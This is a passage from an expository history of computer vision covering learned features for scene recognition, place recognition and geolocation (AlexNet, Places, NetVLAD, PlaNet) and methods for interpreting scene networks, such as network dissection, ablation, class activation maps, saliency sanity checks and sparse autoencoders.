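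Visual words were harder to interpret. A person can display the patches behind one of FAB-MAP's words and see that they are mostly window corners. Cummins and Newman also coloured the words that two photographs had in common. But FAB-MAP could reject a pair with many coloured words and accept one with few, because the result also depended on the tree and the training photographs, which the colouring didn't show.

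Im2GPS could display the photographs from which it took a location. These visibly resembled the new photograph, but the resemblance might come from the houses, the colour of the sky or the angle of the camera. A list of similar pictures would have explained little about the largest scene classifier's decisions. That system added up similarities from about a dozen kinds of measurement, weighted each kind by the fourth power of its accuracy, and fitted a separate classifier for each of the 397 categories. When it labelled a skatepark "van interior", researchers had no written rule about skateparks or vans to correct.

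## Networks learn their own features, 2012–2019

In the scene and place recognition programs of the 2000s, researchers designed the image measurements by hand and fitted only the weight of each one to labelled photographs. More photographs could improve the weights, but not the measurements themselves, such as edge filters and SIFT descriptors. From 2012, researchers fitted the measurements to the photographs too, using convolutional neural networks, whose principles dated from the 1980s. Later models have beaten all the scores from this period, but the comparisons made then still help to show where the improvement came from.

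### Filters, layers and a loss

A filter is a small grid of weights. A three-by-three filter might have −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right. The program applies it to a patch of a grey picture by multiplying each weight by the pixel under it and adding up the results. If the patch has a brightness of 10 on the left and 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10, or 570. On an evenly lit wall, the sum is zero. The program repeats this at every position, which produces a map of where the picture gets brighter from left to right. It then usually sets negative values to zero.

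Filters in the next layer do the same to the maps from the previous layer. One might detect corners by combining a map of vertical edges with a map of horizontal ones. Between some layers, the program keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of an edge matters less.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a network with five such layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. Researchers call it AlexNet, after its first author. Its first layer has 96 filters, and its fifth leaves 256 maps of six by six values. The final layers combine these 9,216 values in weighted sums, ending with one score s for each category. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss measures how badly they fit the label that a person gave:

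p(category) = e^s(category) ÷ (sum of e^s over all categories)

loss = −log p(correct category)

If the scores are 2 for "kitchen", 1 for "bedroom" and 0 for "office", the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.41 if the photograph shows a kitchen and 1.41 if it shows a bedroom.

The fitting procedure works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

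new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss ÷ change in weight)

For each score, this ratio is the category's probability, with 1 subtracted if the category is correct. If the picture shows a bedroom, the ratio is 0.67 for kitchen, 0.09 for office and −0.76 for bedroom, so the bedroom score should rise and the others should fall. Consider the weight that connects the bedroom score to a unit (one element of the network) with an activity of 3. The weight's ratio is −0.76 × 3, or about −2.3, so a step size of 0.01 raises the weight by 0.023.

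A weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. The procedure therefore works backwards from the output, multiplying the ratios along each path from the weight to the loss and adding the products. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, every part of the picture contributes to its correction. Nobody specifies what a filter should detect. It starts with random weights and becomes an edge detector only if detecting edges lowers the loss over many photographs. Most first-layer filters end up responding to edges or colour contrasts, rather like the filters Oliva and Torralba had chosen by hand. Researchers needed separate experiments to find out what the deeper units respond to.

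Chatfield (2014) points out in *Return of the Devil* that the structure of these networks is still handcrafted, even though their many parameters come from data. People choose the number of layers, the size of the filters and the rule that adjusts the filters, but these choices don't specify objects to look for, such as stoves or windows.

### The 2012 contest

AlexNet became famous through an annual contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly of objects. Entrants received about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. By the top-5 measure, a version of AlexNet was wrong on 15.3% of the test pictures, while the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, was wrong on 26.2%. Most vision researchers had assumed that people who understood the task needed to design a vision system carefully. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer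 of these networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design such a system. AlexNet gave little insight into design either, but after 2012 it was hard to argue that a system needed to provide such insight to be accurate.

### Seven million pictures of places, then ten

Networks trained on ImageNet gave mixed results on scenes at first. Researchers could take such a network and use the activity of one of its last layers as ready-made features for another task. By mid-2014, according to KTH's *Benchmark of Deep Learning Representations for Visual Recognition*, these features scored 40.9% on the 397 scene categories of the SUN database, while the best system without a network scored 47.2%. On the 67 indoor categories of Quattoni and Torralba, the network features led 69.0% to 64.0%.

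In *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014) suspected that the training pictures were the problem, because a photograph of a single object shows little of how a room or street is laid out. They therefore built Places, a collection of scene pictures about 60 times the size of the SUN database. Its labels name kinds of place, such as kitchen, rather than specific locations.

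To find varied pictures, the researchers combined each category name with 696 adjectives and ran the phrases through three image search engines, which returned both messy and stylish kitchens. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged one picture at a time. In the first round the default answer was "no", so workers had to act to accept a picture. In the second round, workers judged the accepted pictures again with "yes" as the default, and changed a quarter of them to "no". The researchers added 60 pictures with known answers to each batch of 750, and discarded batches with less than 90% of those 60 judged correctly. The result was 7,076,580 pictures in 476 categories.

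The workers were given a definition of the category and some examples, but never had to explain their judgments. The researchers were teaching by example, as Polanyi's teachers did, but on a much larger scale.

In *Places*, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018) used a network to enlarge the collection. They trained AlexNet on 1,000 pictures per category and ran it on 53 million leftover downloads. Its first guess was right only 32% of the time, but that was good enough to make a shortlist. For categories that were short of pictures, workers checked the downloads that the network had classified with a confidence above 0.8. This added about three million pictures, although probably not the most unusual ones, since a network tends to give high confidence to pictures like those it was trained on.

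The researchers also merged 46 pairs of near-synonyms, such as "garbage dump" and "landfill". For 53 pairs that workers kept confusing, such as pond and lake, they replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice of one category, the other or neither. The finished collection had 10,624,928 pictures in 434 categories.

### One network design, two kinds of training picture

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues trained a network almost identical in design to AlexNet on 2.4 million pictures from 205 of their categories. Training took about six days on one graphics processor. They compared this network with one of the same design trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. For each test, they took the 4,096 numbers that each network computed just before its output and trained the same kind of simple classifier on them. In the test on SUN's 397 categories, for example, they trained the classifier on 50 labelled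 pictures per category.

| Test | Trained on scenes | Trained on objects |
|---|---|---|
| SUN, 397 scene categories | 54.3% | 42.6% |
| MIT Indoor67, 67 indoor scenes | 68.2% | 56.8% |
| Scene15, 15 scene categories | 90.2% | 84.2% |
| Caltech101, objects | 65.2% | 87.2% |
| Caltech256, objects | 45.6% | 67.2% |

The features had adapted to the kind of picture in the training set. The scene network had about twice as many training pictures, which might explain its lead on scenes but not why it was more than 20 points behind on objects.

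Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, repeated the comparison with two newer designs. The gap persisted in both, and one of them, known as VGG, raised the scores for scenes and objects alike. Set beside hand-designed features, the results on the two hardest scene tests were as follows:

| Features | SUN, 397 categories | MIT Indoor67 |
|---|---|---|
| GIST, hand-designed | 16.3% | – |
| About a dozen hand-designed kinds combined | 37.5% | – |
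| Best earlier system with hand-designed features | 47.2% | 66.9% |
| AlexNet design, trained on objects | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| AlexNet design, trained on scenes | 54.3% | 68.2% |
| VGG, trained on objects | 48.3% | 64.9% |
| VGG, trained on scenes | 63.2% | 76.5% |

On the indoor test, the first scene network beat the best hand-designed system by little more than a percentage point. Scores also depended on how researchers used the features. Aalto University's *Convolutional Network Features for Scene Recognition* reports scores of 45% to 46% on the 397 categories for networks trained mostly on objects. The Aalto researchers reached 54.7%, level with the first scene network, by combining several networks and adding a spatial pyramid, the hand-designed scheme for recording rough layout. So an old idea about layout could supply part of what the scene network had learned.

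By 2016, systems built around such networks scored about 67% on the 397 categories, close to the 68.5% that the most reliable human participants scored in 2010. They did worse outside the benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues put their first scene network online and invited visitors to upload photographs. According to 9,925 pieces of feedback, the network's five best guesses included the right answer about 72% of the time, compared with 81% on the Places test pictures. Visitors chose their own pictures, and some did not show places.

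Some errors came from unusual activities. The VGG network labelled a group photograph taken on a construction site as "martial arts gym", and a junkyard where people were camping as "campsite", which is hardly a mistake. To handle the junkyard correctly, a rule writer would have had to foresee people camping in one, and the network's training pictures apparently included too few such scenes.

### One street corner in different years

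Place recognition needs almost the opposite kind of features from scene recognition. A scene network should produce similar numbers for any two house fronts, but a robot looking for one particular street needs to tell them apart. *NetVLAD* (Arandjelović, Gronat and colleagues, 2015) tested ready-made features on street pictures from Pittsburgh, keeping only the largest value in each of the network's last feature maps. The top match was correct for 33.5% of the queries with features from the object network, and for 24.8% with those from the Places network.

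They then fitted a network to the task itself, starting from VLAD, a hand-designed way of summarising local features. A bag of visual words only counts how many patches fall nearest to each word, whereas VLAD also records how those patches differ from the word's centre, or typical example. Suppose a single number describes each patch, and a word's centre is 5. A picture with patches at 6 and 7 and another with patches at 3 and 4 both contain the word twice. VLAD adds up the differences from the centre, which gives 3 for the first picture and −3 for the second.

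With longer descriptions, the sum for word k and the jth number in each description is

V(j, k) = sum over patches i of aₖ(xᵢ) × (xᵢ(j) − cₖ(j))

where xᵢ describes patch i and cₖ is the centre of word k. In the original VLAD, aₖ(xᵢ) is 1 if k is the nearest word and 0 otherwise. That is awkward for a fitting procedure, because a tiny change in a weight either has no effect on the assignment or flips it completely. NetVLAD divides each patch among the words instead:

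aₖ(xᵢ) = e^(wₖ·xᵢ + bₖ) ÷ (sum of e^(wₘ·xᵢ + bₘ) over all words m)

The shares add up to 1 and change smoothly, so the procedure can adjust w, b and c along with the filters. The point cₖ no longer has to be the centre of its group. If two different streets have similar windows, the procedure can move cₖ until the differences from it distinguish the windows. With 64 words and 256 numbers per patch, the summary has 16,384 numbers, which the researchers compressed to 4,096 for some tests.

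The training pictures came from Google Street View, which keeps panoramas of the same spots from different years. Two panoramas taken within ten metres of each other probably show the same place, but the views cut from them may face opposite ways. The loss therefore uses only the nearby view whose summary is closest to the query's, and compares it with views from more than 25 metres away:

loss = sum over distant views of max(0, d²(query, best nearby view) + m − d²(query, distant view))

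Here d is the distance between two summaries, and m is a margin of 0.1. If the squared distance to the best nearby view is 0.50 and to a view of another street is 0.55, the loss is 0.05, and the procedure adjusts the weights to widen the gap between the two distances. Once the squared distance to the other street reaches 0.60, that view adds nothing to the loss. Most randomly chosen streets are easy to reject, so the researchers trained mainly on the distant views that the network found most confusing.

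To see what the fitting achieved, they started from AlexNet with its ImageNet weights and fitted more and more of it to street pictures. The scores are recall at 1 on a set of 10,000 stored Pittsburgh pictures:

| Parts fitted to street pictures | With VLAD or NetVLAD | With largest values only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 33.5% |
| NetVLAD layer only | 80.5% | – |
| Also the last convolutional layer | 84.1% | 63.8% |
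| Also the two layers before it | 85.5% | 69.8% |
| Whole network | 84.2% | 68.5% |

Every row uses the same design, pictures and test, so the gain comes from training. Most of the gain came from learning how to summarise the features rather than from changing them. Where there was no summary to train, changing the filters more than doubled the score. On a larger Pittsburgh test, with about 84,000 stored pictures, training raised recall from 55.0% to 81.0%.

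Arandjelović and colleagues used the same kind of summary to compare their networks with hand-designed features. They applied VLAD to RootSIFT, a variant of the SIFT descriptor, and compressed the result to 4,096 numbers, as they had for their best network. RootSIFT beat most of the ready-made network features. The network fitted to streets clearly beat RootSIFT on every place-recognition test, including one in Tokyo where the queries were phone pictures taken by day, at sunset and at night, but the stored pictures were all taken by day. Learned features therefore had to come from training on the right task to be reliably better than hand-designed ones. The best network had also started from ImageNet training, so its advantage over RootSIFT does not come from street pictures alone.

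Training on Pittsburgh streets lowered a standard retrieval score from 82.1 to 79.9 on a collection of holiday photographs that included boats, bears and underwater scenes. Noh (2017) notes in *Large Scale Image Retrieval* that hand-designed features still performed strongly in systems that needed high precision, provided a further step checked whether the matching points had a consistent geometry.

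### The Earth in 26,263 cells

Im2GPS had estimated where a photograph was taken by finding similar ones in a collection. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) instead treated geolocation as classification, with regions of the Earth as the categories.

PlaNet (2016) projected the six faces of a cube onto the globe and split regions into four until none contained more than 10,000 training photographs. It then dropped regions with fewer than 50, which removed the poles and most of the open ocean. The remaining 26,263 cells are small in cities and large in deserts. A network with 97 million parameters learned to estimate the probability that a photograph was taken in each cell, using the same kind of loss as a scene classifier. Training on 91 million photographs from the web took two and a half months on 200 processor cores.

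A network could output a latitude and longitude directly, but it could then give only one point for each photo. Weyand and colleagues give the example of a fjord that could be in Norway or New Zealand. PlaNet can assign some probability to each, while a network trained to minimise average squared error may output a point between them, where there are no fjords.

They tested it on the 237 photographs used for Im2GPS, against an improved version of that system:

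| Within | Im2GPS, improved | PlaNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| 25 km | 21.9% | 24.5% |
| 200 km | 32.1% | 37.6% |
| 750 km | 35.4% | 53.6% |
| 2,500 km | 51.9% | 71.3% |

Because the test was so small, PlaNet's threefold lead at one kilometre was a matter of about 20 photographs against 6. Its lead at 750 kilometres, about 127 against 84, is more convincing. Most of the test photographs had been chosen because they contained some clue to their location. On 2.3 million Flickr photographs that were not selected this way, PlaNet placed 3.6% within one kilometre of their true location and 28.4% within 750.

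PlaNet's gain depended on the kind of photograph. For famous buildings, Im2GPS had a median error of 61 kilometres, against PlaNet's 75, because it could find another picture of the same building in its collection, while PlaNet could only output the centre of a cell. For city scenes without a landmark, where PlaNet had to generalise from other streets in the region, its median error was 213 kilometres, against 3,375 for Im2GPS.

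*CPlaNet* (2018), a successor, reduced the problem of cell size by combining several maps with different cell boundaries. When two maps place a photograph in overlapping cells, the overlap is smaller than either cell. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods, especially at short distances.

Weyand and colleagues also tested PlaNet against ten well-travelled people in GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a Street View scene and mark its location on a map. Each person played five rounds and could not turn or zoom the view, so they saw the same picture as PlaNet. PlaNet won 28 of the 50 rounds. Its median error was 1,132 kilometres, compared with 2,321 for the people. It placed 17 scenes within 750 kilometres of their true location, and the people placed 11.

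The researchers called PlaNet's 28 wins in 50 rounds superhuman, which overstates the result. A fair coin would come up heads at least 28 times in 50 tosses about a quarter of the time, and the human players were well travelled but not experts at the game. PlaNet's advantage is clearer from the errors in kilometres than from the number of wins. The players said they had used signs, vegetation, architecture, the colour of lane markings and the side of the road cars drove on. They also knew that Street View did not cover some countries, such as China. PlaNet was given no list of such clues and learned from photographs and their coordinates alone.

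### Learning, or data and computing power?

More images and faster computers may be the real cause of this progress. Convolutional networks had existed for over twenty years without displacing hand-designed features. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that AlexNet needed both ImageNet and CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general programs on graphics processors. The argument is persuasive as history, but it doesn't show whether hand-designed features would have gained as much from the same resources.

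Comparing PlaNet with Im2GPS does not show how much learned features helped, because PlaNet also had 14 times as many photographs. The ImageNet contest is a fairer comparison, since every entrant received the same labelled pictures. The winning version of AlexNet used some extra training pictures, but averaging the predictions of five networks trained without them still gave an error of 16.4%, about ten points lower than the runner-up's. The data in that comparison was therefore nearly equal, although the computing power was not.

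In the Places experiments, more training pictures improved scene recognition even when the features stayed fixed. Zhou and colleagues took features from the object network and fitted only a classifier to 88 scene categories. On test pictures from the SUN database, the classifier scored 63.3% when trained on SUN's own pictures and 69.5% when trained on the far larger Places collection. Fitting the features as well brought a further gain. On the 205 Places categories, a classifier using object features scored 40.8% and the scene network scored 50.0%, though the network was also trained on more than twice as many scene pictures.

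The best evidence that more training pictures were not enough comes from Arandjelović and colleagues, who trained the same network twice on Pittsburgh streets. Recall at 1 was 38.7% after training on queries and matches photographed at the same time, and 68.5% after training on pictures from different times. When all the pictures of a street date from the same day, they show the same parked cars, and the network learns to recognise the street by those cars, a mistake that more pictures of the same kind would have reinforced.

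None of these experiments included a rule system like VISIONS or SPAM. They compared learned features with hand-designed features whose weights were already learned, so they don't directly show how written rules would have performed on modern computers. There is still reason to doubt that data alone would have made the rules accurate. A million labelled photographs would give more precise weights for the five findings in the earlier house rule, but its error rates would barely change, because the rule can't use anything else in the photographs.

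## What can be read from inside a scene network, 2014–2026

The 2014 scene network learned from pictures labelled only by place, with no labels for the objects in them. To find out how it distinguished a bedroom from an office, researchers had to experiment on it by altering its input pictures, recording the activity of its units or switching units off.

### Beds and lamps without labels

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) first took photographs that a scene network labelled correctly and in which people had outlined every object. A program removed one object at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct category, until the network's label changed. This left roughly the minimum the network needed. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. A bookcase remained in 96% of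 bookstores.

The bed clearly mattered, but the network might have been responding to any large patch of pale cloth. Zhou and colleagues therefore examined the 256 units of the last convolutional layer. For each unit, they took the pictures that activated it most and covered a small square of each one, in about 5,000 positions. The unit's activity changed only when the square fell in a certain region, on average about 72 pixels wide, although each unit could in principle draw on a region 195 pixels wide.

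Online workers then looked at the highlighted regions of the 60 pictures that activated each unit most. They described what the regions had in common and marked any that did not fit. By their descriptions, six units detected lamps, each a different type. Nine detected people and 15 detected buildings. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet, which has many animal categories, had 15 units for dogs.

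The number of units that detected an object correlated moderately (0.54) with how common the object was in scene pictures, and more strongly (0.84) with how often it was the best object for telling one scene category from the others. Training had thus produced detectors for many of the objects that a rule writer would want to know about.

However, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may respond to textures or parts, or that the network had not finished learning. The descriptions also cover only each unit's strongest responses, so a unit whose top 60 pictures all show lamps might also respond, a little less strongly, to hats.

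### Scoring the match between a unit and a word

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' descriptions with a measurement. They assembled pictures labelled with nearly 1,200 concepts, including colours, materials, parts and objects, mostly pixel by pixel. Their method handles each unit as follows:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the unit's activity at every position.
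2. Find the level of activity that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's maps to the size of the pictures and mark the areas above that level.
4. Compare the marked areas with the areas labelled as each concept, across the whole collection.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest overlap, if the overlap is more than 0.04.

The overlap is

overlap = (pixels in both areas) ÷ (pixels in at least one of them)

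If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 300 pixels are in both, the overlap is 300 ÷ 3,700, or 0.08. The unit counts as a lamp detector, even though 70% of the pixels it marks are not part of a lamp and it misses 90% of the lamp area.

The method needs a low threshold because each unit marks so little of the pictures. If sky covers a tenth of all pixels, even a unit that marks only sky can score at most about 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that the threshold affected how many detectors each network had, but not how the networks ranked.

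People also judged whether each name described most of the regions that activated the unit. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's names, because the collection lacked words for many simple patterns. Some units fit more than one name. People described one unit as detecting windows, while the method labelled it "chequered". Both names can fit the same photographs, but only a detector of chequered patterns would be expected to respond to a chessboard.

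Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units mean anything. They replaced the 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them that preserved all the information. If the next layer first undoes the mixing, the network gives exactly the same answers. Yet the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. The low threshold alone therefore cannot explain the units' names, because the same threshold was used for the mixtures.

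The experiment also shows that a network can be just as accurate when its units are much harder to interpret. Training methods can have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the units' activity during training, raised accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of units that matched concepts.

### Switching units off

A unit may respond reliably to snow without affecting the network's answer, for instance because later layers give it almost no weight. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues used ablation to find out which units matter. They forced chosen units to output zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. They used a VGG network trained on 365 scene categories, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer.

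They first ranked the units by how much the loss of each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on pictures they had not used for the ranking:

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
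| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| None (guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing 20 of the network's 512 units left it barely able to recognise ski resorts but hardly changed its overall accuracy. With only those 20 units, it still recognised ski resorts well but almost nothing else. The other categories followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a category lowered accuracy on that category to an average of 53.0%, while removing all the other units lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

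If a network's accuracy at recognising a scene falls when a unit is switched off, the network was using that unit. Correlation alone could not show this, because a unit for bright jackets would probably be active in many photographs of ski resorts whether or not the network used it to recognise them.

A small effect from removing a unit is harder to interpret, because another unit may supply the same information. The effect also depends on whether accuracy is measured overall or by category. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing any one unit from a scene network barely affected its overall accuracy. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one category, and the largest drop was 50%.

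Bau and colleagues also tested whether a unit's name still applied on unfamiliar pictures. The network's 365 categories did not include "aeroplane", but one unit seemed to detect aeroplanes in airfields and hangars. Although its overlap score was only 0.09, this unit alone distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Even an accurately named unit can become active when its object is not there, so a list of active units describes what happened in the network but not necessarily what is in the photograph. In one case, changes to the pixels of a ski-resort photograph, too small for a person to see, made the network label it "bedroom". Activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, in parts of the picture where there were none.

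The effect of a unit can also depend on the others. Bau and colleagues studied a second kind of network, which generates pictures of churches. Switching off 20 of its tree units removed about half of the tree area and revealed walls and windows behind them. Bau and colleagues also switched on 20 door units, always to the same level. This added a door to a wall, especially easily at a window, but hardly ever to a tree or the sky, so the result depended on the rest of the scene.

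### Maps of where the evidence is

Attribution maps show which parts of a picture influenced the answer. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class activation mapping. It requires a network with a simple ending, in which the program adds up each unit's activity over the whole picture and calculates each category's score as a weighted sum of these totals. The program can then apply the same weights at each position separately:

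map at a position = sum over units k of wₖ × (activity of unit k at that position)

The score is the sum of the map over all positions. Suppose the category "living room" gives a sofa unit a weight of 0.5 and a stove unit a weight of −0.3. In the four quarters of a photograph, the sofa unit's activity is 0, 0, 4 and 6, and the stove unit's is 5, 0, 0 and 0. The map's values are −1.5, 0, 2 and 3, so the score is 3.5. The third and fourth quarters raise the "living room" score, and the first lowers it.

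Each category has its own weights, so one photograph can have several maps. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded top, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. The weights also show which units matter most for a category in general. For living rooms, these were the units for sofas, tables and fireplaces, and for classrooms, the units for blackboards, chairs and tables. Rebuilding existing networks with this simple ending usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

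The sum is exact, but it applies to positions in the last layer rather than to pixels. Activity at each position depends on a whole region of the picture, so a bright spot over a cushion may partly reflect the armrest beside it.

Other methods work on networks with more complicated final layers. The simplest calculates the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM works like class activation mapping, but uses gradients to weight each unit. Guided backpropagation also calculates gradients for pixels, but discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which produces crisp, attractive outlines of the objects in the picture.

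In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, until nothing learned remained. A map that explains the network's answers should then change completely.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised. Those from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combined it with Grad-CAM, barely changed even when all the weights were random. Maps from methods that multiply the gradients by the picture still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original.

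In a second test, the researchers trained small networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise their training pictures and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if its shape had determined the answer.

Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces very similar pictures. They show why for a network with a single filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter's nearby outputs are above zero. That pattern is the same throughout an evenly coloured area but different at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter's weights are random. Multiplying the map by the picture also makes it zero wherever the picture's pixels are zero, such as in the black background of a digit, whatever the network has learned.

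*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the pictures used. When a picture contains a single bird, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mostly to the bird, so similar maps are less surprising. The paper describes tests on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. In these tests, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, gave visibly different maps for an untrained network, and performed as well as plain gradients. Scenes usually contain many objects, so they are more like the two-object pictures. However, neither set of experiments used scene networks, and both show that a convincing map is not enough without a comparison.

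### Objects that separate France, India and Japan

An attribution map often highlights a broad patch of a street without showing whether the road sign or the wall behind it mattered. In *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) tried to divide such patches into objects. Their network, trained on about 100,000 street photographs from France, India and Japan, identified the correct country for 87.4% of test pictures.

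They then applied their method to another 600 photographs. The method keeps the brightest part of the attribution map and uses a separate program to divide the picture into segments, such as a car or a sign. Each segment has three values: the share of its area inside the bright part, its average brightness on the map, and the brightness at its centre. Its score is the cube root of their product. For example, values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give a score of 0.43. A low value at the centre can exclude a segment whose other two values are high. This may underrate a curved road marking, because its geometric centre can fall on bare tarmac.

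The method draws a slightly enlarged box around each of the best segments. Durrieu and colleagues tested the boxes in two ways:

- In the deletion test, they covered the boxes and measured how far the network's accuracy fell.
- In the insertion test, they covered everything except the boxes and measured how much accuracy remained.

These tests remove parts of the picture, much as ablation removes parts of the network. For comparison, the researchers repeated both tests with random boxes of similar size and total area, ten times for each photograph. Covering the boxes chosen with attribution maps reduced accuracy more than covering random boxes, and showing only the chosen boxes preserved more accuracy than showing only random ones. This held for every map and segmentation program they tried.

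The results also depended on how much of the picture the boxes covered. One segmentation program found few segments and did poorly in the deletion test. Another, which searched for about 200 kinds of clue taken from a GeoGuessr guidebook, found many more segments and did well in both tests. Part of its advantage may have come from covering more of the picture.

Random boxes are also a weak baseline, since many contain mostly sky or road surface. A harder comparison would use boxes around prominent objects that the attribution map had not highlighted. The blank rectangles themselves may cause some of the fall in accuracy, because a photograph full of them is unlike anything in the training set.

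The boxes contained vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings, similar to the clues human players mention. Some contained only part of an object or no recognisable object. The method does not identify the objects or which of their properties mattered. If covering a car changes the answer from Japan to France, the network may have used the car's shape, its number plate, the side of the road it was on, or a trace of the photographer's equipment in that part of the image.

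### Concepts spread over several units

The experiment with random mixtures showed that a network can hold the same information without a separate unit for each concept. Sparse autoencoders are a way of searching for concepts that are spread over several units, in image models as well as language models. They describe the activity of a whole layer, x, as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary:

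x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern of activity across the units, and each f is the strength of that pattern, which is never negative. The dictionary usually has far more patterns than the layer has units. A small additional network calculates the strengths from x, and a fitting procedure adjusts this network and the dictionary together to reduce

loss = (squared difference between x and the sum) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

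The first part rewards accurate descriptions, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards descriptions that use few patterns. Nobody labels the patterns in advance.

In a layer with two units, snow might raise the first by 3 and the second by 1, while water raises the first by 1 and the second by 3. Neither unit alone stands for snow. The dictionary can describe activity of 6 and 2 as snow at strength 2, and activity of 4 and 4 as snow and water, each at strength 1. But a larger dictionary might describe the 4 and 4 activity with a single pattern for frozen lakes. The concepts a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the size of the dictionary and the choice of λ.

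The patterns need the same checks as individual units. A researcher can look at the pictures in which a pattern is strongest, measure its overlap with labelled objects, and subtract it from the layer's activity to see whether the network's answer changes.

Testing the method on an untrained network is also important. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution maps, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, they found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to emotions, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation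 as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against alternatives.

Some researchers doubt that a separate dictionary is always necessary. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) describes recent work in which the interpretability company Goodfire argues that single units in language models are easier to interpret than most people assumed. Most apparently have only one role. This fits what Bau and colleagues saw in scene networks in 2017, where the original units matched far more concepts than random mixtures did.

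### From active concepts to a rule

A rule system like SPAM produced a long trace, but each entry contained a condition and a conclusion. A list of the active units in a scene network gives some of the conditions but doesn't show how the network combines them.

Suppose snow and mountain units are active in a photograph without houses, and the network answers "ski resort". It might require both snow and mountains, or any two out of snow, mountains and houses. The list of active units is the same under both rules, and so are the results of ablation, because switching off either the snow unit or the mountain unit changes the answer. Only a different photograph, such as one of a snowy village on a plain, would distinguish the rules. Such a photograph is easy to think of when there are two possible rules, but 512 units whose activity can take any value allow far too many rules to test in this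 way.

Class activation mapping partly avoids this problem, because the last step of the network is a weighted sum that anyone can print. For "living room", the sum would include large weights for sofas, tables and fireplaces. However, several of the networks that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt in 2015 had 1,024 units in that sum, and many units in such networks have no clear name. The sum also doesn't explain why the sofa unit responds to a particular sofa, which depends on all the earlier layers.

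Complete explanations exist only for very small networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes work at the Alignment Research Center on networks trained to do simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network the researchers more or less fully understand has 32 adjustable numbers. They put substantial effort into one with 432 but did not fully understand it. AlexNet, by comparison, had 60 million. Hilton's standard for understanding a network is much stricter than finding the units that matter for recognising ski resorts, so failing to meet it does not undermine such partial results.

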